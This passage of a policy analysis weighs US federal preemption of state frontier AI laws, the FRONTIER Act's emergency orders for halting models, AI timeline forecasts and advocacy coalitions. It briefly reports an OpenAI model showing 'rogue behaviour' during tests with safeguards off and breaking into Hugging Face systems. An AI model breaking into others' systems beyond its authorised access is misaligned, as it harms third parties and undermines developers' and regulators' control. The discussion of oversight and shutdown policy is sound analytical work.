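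If the FRONTIER Act had been in force, it would have blocked part of OpenAI's request, because section 9(b) bars new state duties to report incidents. But OpenAI also wanted developers to monitor models during training and strengthen their cybersecurity (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Section 9(b) does not clearly cover duties like these, which are meant to make models safer. California might have been able to require developers to monitor their models for break-ins, but not to report any they found. GAAIA would probably have blocked both requirements.

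States did start asking questions sooner. California held its hearing 51 days before Hawley's. Congress was on its August break for much of that time, and Trahan said it had to hold hearings and advance the FRONTIER Act when it returned. Neither hearing forced OpenAI to change anything, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, declined an invitation to Hawley's. Other senators wrote to the company. Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked it to let federal cybersecurity agencies assess its models, according to Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach*.

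California also missed an earlier chance to act, although Congress had not blocked it from doing so. SB 1047 would have required outside audits and a means of shutting models down, and state Sen. Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told Mission Local that he thinks it would have covered the attack. Gov. Newsom vetoed it in 2024, after eight of California's members of Congress wrote to him that the concerns behind it were hypothetical.

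### What Ohio did after a train derailment

Ohio's response to a railway accident supports the argument better. On February 3, 2023, a freight train carrying toxic chemicals derailed in East Palestine. On March 31, 56 days later, Gov. Mike DeWine signed a law that, among other things, required freight trains to have crews of at least two people. U.S. senators from both parties introduced a rail safety bill on March 1. It cleared a committee in May but never got a vote in the full Senate. Federal railway officials issued their own rule on crew size in April 2024, about 14 months after the accident.

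Ohio was lucky that its legislators had to pass a transport budget that spring anyway, and they added the rail provisions to it. Federal railway law also helped, because it lets states regulate a safety subject until a federal rule covers it. The railways' trade association still sued, arguing that federal law preempted the crew requirement, but the governor had already signed a new rule while people were still angry. Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act has no similar opening, since its ban would apply even before the federal rules were in place.

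But the first strong government order came from Washington. On February 21, 18 days after the derailment, the federal Environmental Protection Agency used a power it already had to order the railway company to clean up the site and pay for it. The federal government was slower than Ohio, though, at changing the rules for future trains.

### How a federal emergency order would work

Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives bill sets out how the Secretary of Commerce could halt a dangerous model. The procedure has six steps:

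1. **A warning.** The Secretary can act on information from any source. If a licensed assessor (IVO) finds that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the case to the Secretary within 72 hours.
2. **A provisional order.** The Secretary makes a preliminary determination that the risk is present or impending. The developer normally gets notice, a hearing and a chance to fix the problem first. If there is no time, the Secretary can skip this step but must explain why in writing.
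3. **A hearing.** The developer has 10 days to ask for an expedited hearing on the order. The Secretary must rule within 30 days of the request and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
4. **A final order.** The Secretary makes a full written finding, including the facts behind it. If Commerce has published technical methods for judging such risks, officials must apply them. A final order lasts 90 days.
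5. **Renewal.** The Secretary can renew a final order for up to 90 days at a time, with no limit on the number of renewals, but must make a new finding each time based on current facts.
6. **Court review.** The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. The order stays in force unless the court suspends it or sets it aside. Apart from constitutional claims, no court can review a provisional order before there is a final one.

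A provisional order takes effect when the developer receives it. The Secretary can restrict training, release or use inside the company, and can limit the order to certain users or purposes. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, the order also covers modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not escape the order by making a small change and renaming the model.

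Besides the civil penalties of up to $10 million a day, anyone who wilfully breaks an order can face a criminal fine of up to $1 million and up to 10 years in prison. The Secretary must send a copy of each order to several congressional committees within three days.

A provisional order lapses after 45 days, or seven days after the Secretary rules on a hearing request if that comes sooner. If a developer received an order on March 1 and asked for a hearing on March 6, the Secretary would have to rule by April 5, and the order would end by April 12. A final order issued on April 12 would last until July 11. But the Secretary can issue a final order only while a provisional order is in force, and cannot issue a second provisional order without materially different facts. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, the department could lose its power to stop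 the model even if the danger were unchanged.

Section 8 could have applied to OpenAI in July 2026, because it covers tests of unreleased models. The Secretary would have needed to find an imminent catastrophic risk, and as far as anyone has reported, the Hugging Face attack did not come close to causing harm on that scale. But an official could reasonably have concluded that further tests with the safeguards off might lead to something much worse. Hawley called OpenAI "reckless" for continuing its tests after it detected rogue behaviour. An order could have stopped those tests, but it could not have prevented a break-in that officials didn't know about.

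### What happens if the Secretary does not act?

Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could not use another law for that purpose unless it expressly referred to section 8. An order that broke this rule would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue to block it.

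The clause would probably rule out a repeat of the June export-control order against Fable 5 if officials acted largely because they feared an imminent catastrophe. They could still restrict a model for another reason, such as keeping it from a foreign military. The outcome of a lawsuit would then depend on the government's real motive, and the clause might push officials to describe their fears less openly.

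Section 8 does not require the Secretary to use the power. An IVO's referral is only "for consideration", and the bill sets no deadline for an answer. The president could press the Secretary to act or appoint someone else, but could not issue the order under a different law. Courts are also reluctant to make agencies use discretionary powers, as the Supreme Court explained in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). Advocates who doubt this administration would therefore rely heavily on one of its officials.

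Several weaker options would remain. The Under Secretary for AI Security could order a new assessment of a very large developer after an incident. The US Attorney General could ask a court to make a developer follow its own safety plan, which might stop a release the plan forbids. State attorneys general who had opted into the federal system could do the same.

Those state officials could also opt in to receive IVO referrals. A state attorney general might then learn that a licensed assessor had found an imminent catastrophe, while the Secretary took no action. The exclusivity clause binds only federal officials, so it would not by itself stop the state from acting. But developers would argue that a state order to halt the model obstructed the federal procedure, with its hearings and time limits, and a court might agree.

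General state law is a safer route because section 9 expressly preserves it. On September 29, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in a California court under the state's computer-access law. The group wants an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, according to Liu. OpenAI says the suit has no merit. The case needed no new law, but it could begin only after a break-in, and the group filed it 70 days after OpenAI's disclosure.

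### Could a state stop a model, or Congress reopen the question?

Supporters of a federal law can reply that states are badly placed to stop a model used nationwide. New York can forbid a company to offer the model there, but it cannot easily control a data centre in Texas. California has more power over OpenAI and Anthropic because both have their headquarters there, though courts might still object if the state tried to control business elsewhere. Neither a state nor a federal order can recall copies of a model whose weights anyone can download. Rep. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat who opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local after the attack that he still preferred federal regulation.

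This reply is persuasive about halting a dangerous model. A willing Secretary could serve an order on the day of the disaster, while a state without that power would need weeks to create it. The reply is less persuasive about disclosure and audits. If one large state makes a company publish its incident reports, everyone in the country can read them. Disclosure and audits are the subjects on which the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause would bar new state rules, and they are also where states can best help the rest of the country.

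Another reply is that a real disaster would move Congress to strengthen the federal law or give states their powers back. Congress can act quickly. President George W. Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act 45 days after the September 11, 2001, attacks. In November 2026, House members from both parties formed an AI caucus meant to serve as a rapid-response body after serious failures, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

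Events since July give little reason to hope that a smaller incident would be enough. Neither Fiefia nor his fellow panellist Alan Butler expected a comprehensive federal AI law within a year. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will have a 56–44 Senate majority in January, but that is four votes short of the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster. The same elections gave the party full control of six more state governments.

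Congress could also write the exception before the disaster. It could suspend the ban on state rules for a year after an AI incident whose harm exceeded a set level, and require the Secretary to answer every IVO referral within a few days. A threshold of 50 deaths would be easy to verify, but the July attack would not have met it. States that wanted to act on a warning would need an earlier trigger, such as a developer's own report that it had lost control of a model. Companies would then have a reason not to file these reports, so Congress would have to punish concealment heavily.

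## Do short AI timelines favour taking the deal or refusing it?

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated capability, such as writing software without human engineers. A short timeline can support either taking the deal or refusing it. Someone who expects that capability in 2028 might give up state authority for a federal law now, because a state law passed in 2029 would come too late. Someone else with the same forecast might refuse, because a three-year freeze would stop states from acting in the years when the danger arrives.

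### Two forecasts of different events

The best-known short forecasts concern an "automated coder", an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for it (the date by which he thinks it is as likely as not to have arrived) from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The project later reported slightly shorter timelines overall. A third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, put the chance of an automated coder at 60 per cent by January 2030 and 80 per cent by January 2035.

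A simple version of Kokotajlo's calculation shows how sensitive these dates are to the estimate of how much AI speeds up engineers today. He estimates that AI already makes engineers at the leading companies twice as fast, and that an automated coder would correspond to a twentyfold speedup. He assumes that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months. Going from a gain of 1 to a gain of 19 takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which points to 2028. But a study by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found a speedup of only 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thought those numbers were too low because of who had agreed to take part, and Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value. Starting from a speedup of 1.04, which is a gain of 0.04, the same calculation gives about 44 months and points to 2030.

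All these forecasts assume that companies develop AI as fast as is technically feasible and that governments don't slow them down. The real date could be later if governments do, or if companies keep pausing their own training, as OpenAI did in 2026.

The AI Futures Project also forecasts a later event, the arrival of AI that can match or beat the best human experts in nearly every kind of intellectual work. It uses this definition when it plots its forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI). It is uncertain how soon this second event would follow the first. Halstead capped the gap at two, five or ten years in about three quarters of his simulations and set no cap in the rest.

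A company could therefore replace its programmers with AI in 2028 and still need years to build AGI, which would also match top experts in every other field. An advocate who uses a forecast for automated coding or for AGI to argue about preemption first has to say which capability would make the absence of state laws matter.

More data may not settle the question before Congress votes. Lifland and Kokotajlo chose different values for some of the model's parameters. According to the AI Futures Project, Lifland guessed that their biggest difference outside the model was a "pure vibes-level difference" in how far each expects recent progress in coding to go. The group also thinks another year of data could leave it less certain if progress slowed, because the remaining probability would be spread over many more years.

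### If the danger is close

Leicht comes closest to using a short timeline as a reason to accept the deal. He noted in 2025 that the next Congress would not take office until January 2027, which he considered a long way off in terms of model generations or progress towards automated software engineering. But his main reason for haste was that he expected safety groups to lose political influence.

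Bullock relies more on the dates themselves, arguing for building federal capacity now in case a national security crisis comes within two years. Without legislation, he expects the White House and the security agencies to deal with dangerous models case by case, as they did with Fable 5. Knapp also argues from urgency, writing that each lost day threatens "humanity itself", but he concludes that Congress should not let preemption delay the rest of a bill.

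The complete case for accepting is a reconstruction from these pieces, and none of the three has published it in this form:

1. The dangerous period will begin within a few years.
2. Congress will have one good chance to legislate before then.
3. State laws passed after that chance would take effect too late to help.
4. Advocates should therefore give up state authority if that is what it takes to get a federal law now.

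The second step is the weakest. Leicht saw a "rare window" in the autumn of 2025. That November, Bullock wrote in a post for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) that most likely nothing would come of the opportunity. Nothing did, but about eight months later the House had a much stronger bill. Congress evidently gets more than one chance, although someone who expects automated coders in 2028 cannot count on many more.

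The argument for refusing on a short timeline has a clearer public advocate, Doug Fiefia. Keith reports Fiefia's concern that a three-year freeze would stop states from responding to new risks as the technology changes. Bullock's objection that GAAIA would block the state laws of 2027 to 2029 rests on the same worry, because he expected the risks to become harder to deny as models improved.

Lawsuits would make this worse. In June, 203 state legislators from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter against GAAIA warning that companies would "weaponize such a provision in court", according to Broadband Breakfast. A state that won a two-year case over whether its law regulated development would still have lost most of the three years.

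Slow federal preparation is a danger for the same reason. In her markup of OpenAI's June blueprint, Khan says the real hazard is sequencing. Congress can displace state laws with a sentence, but developing metrics for loss of control or for AI that improves itself, and training and certifying people to apply them, would take years. A two-year gap between displacing state laws and having the federal system ready would be regrettable on a long timeline, but if automated coders arrive in 2028, it could cover the whole period in which the rules were supposed to help.

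A weak federal law could also use up the political attention that a stronger one needs. Hashim raised this fear about Anthropic's draft bill, and Bullock worried that GAAIA would lock in a framework that was good by 2026 standards but later inadequate. Neither argued from short timelines. A version that does, again a reconstruction, is that Congress passes a thin law in 2027, treats frontier AI as settled, and has no time to return to it before the dangerous systems appear. The events of 2026 count somewhat against this, since Mythos and the Hugging Face attack each brought Congress back to the subject within weeks. But with a law already in place, members who oppose regulation could easily reply next time that Congress has already acted.

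### If there is more time

People who expect slower progress also have reasons to refuse the deal. The Carnegie Endowment suggested in 2025 that state experiments with transparency rules may be valuable in the near term, and that policymakers should try different approaches before deciding who regulates what. Fiefia likewise calls the states "laboratories of democracy". Writing for LawAI, Bullock argues that preemption should be narrow and open to later correction, which supports the same conclusion.

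None of them bases this on a forecast that dangerous AI is far away, and Bullock plainly doesn't believe it is. The link to long timelines is an inference. If the country has 15 years, it has time to find out which rules work before choosing a national one, and a freeze would stop states from producing that evidence. For example, Illinois's first audits are due in 2028, so by 2030 officials could compare Illinois developers' audited plans with what the same companies did before the audits began. If GAAIA's preemption had begun in January 2027, it would have ended that experiment before the first audit.

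The long-timeline case for accepting the deal starts from how slowly institutions grow. Bullock points out that the Commerce Department took decades to become skilled at writing complex rules. Ball's proposal at Hyperdimensional would suit this view because the federal duties would be permanent, while the preemption would end after three years. Neither man argues that advocates should accept a deal because AI is far off. But someone who expects long timelines could reason that an agency founded in 2027 would have several administrations to recover from a poor start before it was needed.

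ARI's *The path for federal frontier AI governance* describes an institution that could develop in this way. Because no market of independent assessors exists yet, ARI wants the government to do the checking at first. The government could gradually hand the work to approved private assessors if a healthy market develops, but it would always keep the power to act when they failed. ARI would allow narrow preemption of state frontier laws only if the federal law met its minimum conditions. The plan also has an advantage for people with short timelines, because government staff could begin testing before private firms had recruited anyone.

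Neither House bill suits supporters of a deal who expect long timelines well. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that GAAIA's main duties would have lapsed with the freeze. The FRONTIER Act's ban on state rules would last as long as its duties.

### How much of the forecast falls inside a three-year freeze?

Suppose Congress had enacted GAAIA with a freeze running from January 1, 2027 to January 1, 2030. Its sponsors never introduced that draft and are now rewriting its successor to let stronger state laws stand.

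The published forecasts give only rough limits on how much probability falls inside the freeze. Halstead gives 60 per cent by January 2030, but a little of that may fall in the last months of 2026, before the freeze, so at most 60 per cent falls inside it. Lifland's April median of mid-2030 puts no more than half inside. Kokotajlo's median of mid-2028 puts about half in the first 18 months of the freeze, and some additional probability in the remainder.

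A fuller calculation needs complete distributions, and the two below are **invented for this example**. Both concern the arrival of an automated coder. On the short one, if it has not arrived by the start of a year, it has a 35 per cent chance of arriving during that year. On the long one, the yearly chance is 6 per cent. Their medians are August 2028 and early 2038. If *h* is the yearly chance, the share that falls inside a three-year freeze is

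1 − (1 − *h*)³,

which is 73 per cent for the short distribution and 17 per cent for the long one. The table splits the freeze in two, because GAAIA would have given large developers a year to comply with their main duties.

| When the automated coder arrives | What would apply under GAAIA | Short distribution | Long distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | States frozen, main federal duties not yet binding | 35% | 6% |
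| 2028 or 2029 | States frozen, federal duties binding | 38% | 11% |
| 2030 or later | Freeze and federal duties both over, unless Congress renews them | 27% | 83% |

On the short distribution, nearly half the probability inside the freeze falls in the year when neither set of rules would fully apply. One of Kokotajlo's rougher methods also puts the event in that year. The AI Futures Project estimates that real progress has run at 70 to 90 per cent of the speed predicted in its scenario *AI 2027*. At 75 per cent, automated coders would arrive in mid-2027.

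But the 73 per cent overstates what advocates would lose in future state laws, because those laws also take time to come into effect. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, and its audits begin almost 18 months later. Suppose another state would have signed a similar law in July 2027, to take effect in January 2029. With the freeze, it signs in July 2030 and the law takes effect in January 2032. The public would go without that law from 2029 through 2031, and the chance that the automated coder arrives in those three years is 31 per cent on the short distribution and 15 per cent on the long one. Allowing for the lag between signing and taking effect cuts the short figure by more than half and barely changes the long one.

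This gives some support to the claim that later state laws would come too late. On a short timeline, advocates mostly stand to lose the laws they already have, so keeping SB 53 in force until federal duties begin would be worth more to them than the right to pass something new in 2028. People with long timelines have more reason to worry about what happens after the freeze. They should object most to a ban with no expiry date, because it would also cover the 83 per cent that falls outside a three-year freeze.

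An automated coder matters to safety advocates because it could speed up research that leads to more dangerous systems, not because it would itself be a catastrophe. Those systems might arrive after the freeze had ended, even if the coder arrived during it. Other dangers come sooner, as the Hugging Face attack showed.

### Would the law change what developers do in that window?

The share of probability inside the freeze shows how much is at stake there, but it cannot show whether the deal helps. Let *w* be that share. Let *I* be the deal's net benefit if the event comes during the freeze, and *O* its net benefit if the event comes afterwards. Each compares how safely developers would behave with the deal and without it, so either can be negative. The deal is then worth

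*w* × *I* + (1 − *w*) × *O*.

Advocates should accept the deal on any timeline if *I* and *O* are both positive, and refuse it if both are negative. The forecast can change the answer only when *I* and *O* have opposite signs. For example, a law might do harm at first, because state rules vanish before federal ones work, but eventually build a good agency. With invented values of −4 for *I* and +2 for *O*, that deal is worth about −2.4 on the short distribution and +1.0 on the long one. If a law instead restrains companies quickly and then goes out of date, the signs reverse, and advocates with short timelines are the ones who should accept.

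Advocates who argue about dates may therefore disagree mainly about *I*, which depends on whether the federal law would make companies act differently before 2030. Requiring companies to publish safety plans would change little, since the leading developers already publish them. Licensed assessors could change more by judging whether safeguards are adequate, but ARI's Carson expects the market for such assessors to take years to develop. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could use the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders to stop a model as soon as the bill became law, but Bullock noted in July that Lutnick had generally signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns.

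A shorter timeline gives someone more reason to take the deal if they expect federal officials to make a company delay or contain a dangerous model within those three years, but more reason to refuse if they expect the companies to carry on much as before, with the states no longer able to add to their duties.

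## Would a frontier-only deal divide safety advocates from their allies?

Congress considered broad bans on state AI laws twice in 2025, and both times a coalition much larger than the AI safety community helped stop them. Many of the coalition's members have little interest in frontier models. Safety advocates who accept preemption could lose these allies by trading away laws the allies care about, or by settling their own dispute with the industry and leaving the allies to fight the next attempt at preemption alone.

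### Who defeated the moratorium?

The 2025 moratorium threatened so many kinds of state law that it united people who agree on little else. Public Citizen describes an alliance of Democrats, Republicans, social conservatives, parents' rights groups, medical professionals and groups that protect children online. The Senate Commerce Committee's (2025) list of opponents also includes the Teamsters, the dockworkers' union, state insurance and securities regulators, evangelical Christians, Encode and Anthropic.

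Child-safety groups wanted to keep state limits on social media manipulation and the distribution of child sexual abuse material. Public Citizen listed both limits among the threatened protections. The AFL-CIO (2025), the main federation of American unions, warned senators about worker surveillance, "algorithmic firing" and the automated manipulation of wages. Forty state attorneys general from both parties defended laws they enforce, including rules on deepfakes, spam calls and software that sets rents.

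Several Republican governors wrote to the Senate majority leader on June 27 to defend their states' power to protect residents. A House Democrat later entered their letter in the record of a House Judiciary Committee hearing, published as *AI at a Crossroads* (2026). Populist conservatives such as Senator Josh Hawley and Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene distrusted the technology companies and objected to Washington overriding the states. State legislators from all 50 states also signed a letter opposing preemption. The 260 signers included 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent, according to Public Citizen's *Congress Should Heed State Lawmakers’ Request to Oppose AI Preemption*.

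AI safety groups were mostly protecting laws that did not exist yet, since neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act had been signed. Without the other groups, they would have had little to show senators.

A late compromise failed to split the coalition. Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn proposed a five-year moratorium that exempted state laws on child safety and on the use of people's voices and likenesses, provided those laws did not place an undue or disproportionate burden on AI systems. On June 30 the AFL-CIO told senators that this was "dangerously worse than the original version". Blackburn then withdrew her support, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

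### Whose laws would each bill give up?

A frontier-only clause would mainly preempt state laws that matter to safety advocates, so their allies have less reason to fight it. Safety advocates who accepted a broad clause would also be giving up state laws that matter to their allies in exchange for a federal frontier law.

Bullock thinks a broad preemption clause makes no political sense. He writes in his July article that child-safety laws regulating developers have powerful supporters, and that GAAIA would have overridden such laws without offering any child-safety rules in return. He also expected many child-safety advocates to support GAAIA or stay neutral if its sponsors could show that it overrode only the state frontier laws.

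The table compares the two House bills. The entries for Texas and Colorado under GAAIA are based on Bullock, and those for the two California laws on training data and watermarks are based on the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. The other entries are predictions from the wording of the bills.

| State law | Who would miss it most | GAAIA | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's AB 2013, on publishing summaries of training data | Artists and writers | Preempted | Survives |
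| California's SB 942, on watermarking AI-generated media | Groups fighting deepfakes | Partly preempted | Survives |
| Texas's ban on developing AI intended to produce child sexual abuse material | Child-safety groups | Almost certainly preempted | Survives |
| Colorado's SB 189, the replacement for its algorithmic discrimination law | Civil rights groups and unions | Almost certainly preempted | Survives |
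| State laws on chatbots for children | Child-safety groups | Disputed | Survives |
| Core duties in SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 | AI safety groups | Preempted | Probably preempted |

Trahan's office argued that GAAIA would replace the state rules it preempted. It said that AB 2013 applies to developers of any size, including start-ups and people who release models for free, while the draft would require transparency only from frontier companies. But the federal reports would cover catastrophic risk, so a songwriter could not use them to find out whether a company had trained on her songs. The draft would also replace California's watermark requirement with voluntary standards.

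The Texas law shows how easily a short summary could mislead a potential ally. Trahan's office listed child sexual abuse material among the subjects on which generally applicable state laws would survive. A general ban on possessing such material would have survived, but Texas's ban on building an AI system to produce it applies specifically to AI development, which GAAIA would have barred states from regulating.

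### The reaction to GAAIA

The unions rejected the draft immediately. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), and Sara Nelson, who leads the flight attendants' union, answered "Hard no" in the AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act* and called the draft a giveaway to a handful of trillion-dollar companies at workers' expense.

Better drafting might not have won the unions over. Crystal Weise of the AFL-CIO Tech Institute had told a panel in April that workers need federal, state and municipal protections, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Preemption of State AI Laws Threaten Worker Safety* (2026). Someone who wants all three has no reason to give up state protections, even for a strong federal workplace law.

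In May, the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, had organised more than 40 child-safety, labour, environmental and watchdog groups against a deal. Their letter to Trahan warned of the risk to a Massachusetts law on deepfake "revenge porn" and to state laws that require online services to be safe for children by design. When the draft came out, the project's director, Sacha Haworth, said it traded away child-safety, civil rights and consumer laws "for nothing in return". Her criticism ignores the audits and licensed assessors, but it is a fairer description of what her own allies would have received.

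Haworth's group also published polls of the two sponsors' districts, in Tech Oversight Project's *Obernolte and Trahan’s Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026):

| | Trahan's district | Obernolte's district |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed weakening laws on catastrophic risk | 63% | 56% |
| Opposed weakening laws on chatbots | 71% | 58% |
| Less likely to back a candidate who weakened laws on catastrophic risk | 58% | 43% |
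| Less likely to back a candidate who weakened laws on chatbots | 66% | 53% |

A group campaigning against the bill paid for these polls, and few people would tell a pollster that they want weaker safety laws, so the comparison between subjects is more useful than the overall level of opposition. Voters in both districts were eight to ten points less likely to punish a candidate over catastrophic risk than over chatbots. The gap in opposition to weakening the laws themselves was also eight points in Trahan's district, but only two in Obernolte's. This gives some support to Leicht's view that safety advocates need their allies' issues more than the allies need theirs.

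More than 130 groups signed the June 18 letter organised by Demand Progress, and the coalition extended well beyond technology policy. Demand Progress's published copy lists the Service Employees International Union, Common Sense Media, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, the Writers Guild of America West and a songwriters' guild. Economic Security California Action, one of the three sponsors of SB 53, also signed.

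Some of the laws these groups feared losing were in less danger than others. Tennessee's ELVIS Act protects musicians against AI imitations of their voices, and GAAIA would probably have spared most of it as a law about how people use AI. The signatories had a better case with the laws in Arkansas, Iowa, Kansas and Kentucky that require self-driving cars to show certain abilities before they can operate. Arkansas, for example, requires them to be able to cross railway lines safely. Formally, this is a condition on putting the car on the road, but a company can meet it only by building the ability into the system. Bullock expected courts to look at what a law does in practice.

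The Consumer Federation of America opposed the whole approach. Ben Winters, its director of AI and data privacy, said in the *CFA Statement on the “Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026”* (2026) that Congress could pass any number of strong bipartisan bills it already had.

### The letter from 203 state lawmakers

On June 16, 203 legislators from 42 states asked Congress to reject GAAIA's preemption clause. Michael Moore, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Louis Blessing, an Ohio Republican, led the effort (Office of State Senator Michael Moore, *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy*, 2026).

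The letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), is about children, workers, artists, families and consumers. The signatories feared that preemption would threaten state laws on models trained on copyrighted works or child abuse material, on discrimination against workers and homebuyers, and on privacy. They did not mention the three frontier laws, even though Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's, signed the letter. So an AI safety group helped circulate a letter whose case against preemption rested almost entirely on the concerns of the group's allies.

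The legislators' most specific warning was about the courts. They expected companies to use the clause against "state measures not intended to fall within the scope of GAAIA". But they also described the draft as overriding laws "related to" AI development, which is broader than what it says. Bullock explains the difference by comparing three phrases that Congress could use:

- A ban on state laws "relating to" AI would cover any law with a connection to the subject.
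- A ban on laws that "expressly regulate" AI development would cover only those that name it.
- GAAIA's phrase, "specifically regulating", falls between the two.

The legislators were therefore right that the draft's boundary was uncertain, but they overstated how much it covered. They were also wrong to say that Congress would put no federal framework in place of the state protections. The draft would have created one for frontier safety, though not for the subjects of most of the laws on their list.

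### Who softened after the July bill?

Public Knowledge, a consumer group that works on technology, moved the furthest. In June it warned that GAAIA would stop states from passing even light rules on AI transparency and evaluation, according to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*, from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. After the FRONTIER Act appeared, the group's lawyer Nicholas Garcia backed the bill, writing that "the frontier needs real rules, not voluntary guardrails."

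The FRONTIER Act still bars states from passing new transparency and evaluation rules on catastrophic risk. Public Knowledge therefore accepted part of what it had objected to, after the sponsors left child safety, privacy and consumer protection to the states. This is the clearest evidence that a frontier-only clause can win over a group outside the safety community. But the account comes from the sponsor's office, which had an incentive to say that the group had changed its mind.

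The Alliance for a Better Future, another advocacy group, called the bill "a serious step forward" in a comment included in *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. The group praised the emergency powers and the focus on the most advanced systems, and didn't mention preemption. This shows that it liked the bill in July, which is weaker evidence than a change of mind would be.

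The AFT, Public Citizen, Demand Progress and the Tech Oversight Project are not among the ten commenters in that release. Trahan's office would have had good reason to include them if they had endorsed the bill. Their June statements were about GAAIA, so they do not establish what these groups think of a clause that leaves most of the laws they support alone.

GAAIA had included worker training and better data on the labour market, which the June letter called worth doing. The FRONTIER Act, the July bill, dropped both, so it offers unions nothing, though it also threatens them less. A union could reasonably ignore such a bill, and safety advocates who oppose the trade should expect many of their allies to do so.

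By then, other members of the coalition were working on their own bill. On July 9 two House Democrats introduced the People-First Chatbot Act, which would let people sue over harm from chatbots. Its supporters include the AFT, Mothers Against Media Addiction and the socially conservative Institute for Family Studies, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Celebrates House Introduction of the People-First Chatbot Act* (2026).

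### Could a narrow clause become a broad one?

An ally whose laws are safe under the FRONTIER Act as introduced might still oppose it for fear that Congress would expand its preemption. The industry has shown that it would welcome such a change. TechNet, an association of technology executives, responded to the FRONTIER Act by calling the broader June draft "a constructive starting point". Obernolte hoped to pass the bill as part of a larger package, and negotiators often rewrite packages in the final days before a vote.

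A small change to the bill would be enough to divide safety groups from their allies. The bill's ban on state disclosure rules is limited to catastrophic risk. If negotiators deleted the word "catastrophic", the ban could cover a state law requiring chatbot companies to publish their tests for harm to adults. Safety groups that had already endorsed the bill would have to withdraw their support at the last minute or help pass a law that their allies hated. They could protect themselves by endorsing a particular version of the preemption clause and saying in advance that they would oppose anything broader.

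So far the changes have gone the other way. The sponsors narrowed the clause between June and July, and Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat who co-sponsored both versions, credited researchers, experts and civil society groups in the release from Jay Obernolte's office. In November the sponsors proposed to let state laws stand where they are more protective. But they have not yet had to find votes in the Senate or win over a White House that wanted much broader preemption.

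The risk in court is easier to assess because the bill's text already exists. The FRONTIER Act's clause on incident reports is not limited to catastrophic risk. If a state required developers of warehouse-management AI to report injuries their models contributed to, a developer could argue that the Act bars the requirement. The state could still make employers file the reports, because the bill preserves laws on businesses that use AI, but an employer may not know why the model behaved as it did. A union would therefore have good reason to care about the clause, even though the bill's sponsors wrote it for a different purpose.

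Both sponsors' offices describe the preemption as limited to catastrophic risk. That is not true of incident reports, but the sponsors could make it true with a short amendment. Safety advocates who want to keep the unions' goodwill could ask for this amendment without giving up much.

At the House Judiciary Committee hearing, Representative Hank Johnson, a Georgia Democrat, warned of a different danger, that preempting state AI laws would also block injury claims under common law, the rules that judges develop case by case, unless Congress said otherwise. He based this on *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), in which the Supreme Court held that a federal ban on additional state "requirements" for certain medical devices also blocked such claims. Some of the families whose children had died or been hospitalized after using chatbots attended the hearing.

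He was talking about a moratorium, and both later bills do much more to protect lawsuits. Trahan's office said GAAIA would preserve common-law claims, including product liability. The FRONTIER Act has an exemption for generally applicable laws that should cover an ordinary negligence suit.

Even a weak legal argument can temporarily stop a state from enforcing its law. Jung (2026) reports in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that when the Justice Department joined xAI's case against Colorado in April, the state's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and the court blocked enforcement three days later. That case did not depend on a federal preemption statute, which would have given xAI another argument. If such a statute covered fewer subjects, companies could use it against fewer state laws.

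### Would allies still help next time?

After a frontier deal, companies could return to Congress and ask it to override state laws on chatbots, hiring or deepfakes. Safety groups would have much less of their own to defend in that fight. Allies who foresee this have a reason to oppose even a narrow preemption clause, because it would break up the coalition that defeated the broad ones. Those allies would also have less reason to help if safety groups later wanted Congress to strengthen the frontier law or return powers to the states.

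The allies have already faced a similar offer. In December 2025 House Republicans were promoting a version of the Kids Online Safety Act together with a ban on state AI laws. The ban would have threatened SB 53, which Newsom had signed two months earlier. The Tech Oversight Project (2025) called the child-safety bill "toxic and toothless" and refused to support the combination. A safety group that accepted GAAIA six months later would have been more willing to give up child-safety laws than a child-safety ally had been to give up SB 53. The comparison is not quite fair, because Haworth thought the child-safety bill was a bad one, and no one has yet offered the allies a strong one in exchange for a ban on state AI laws.

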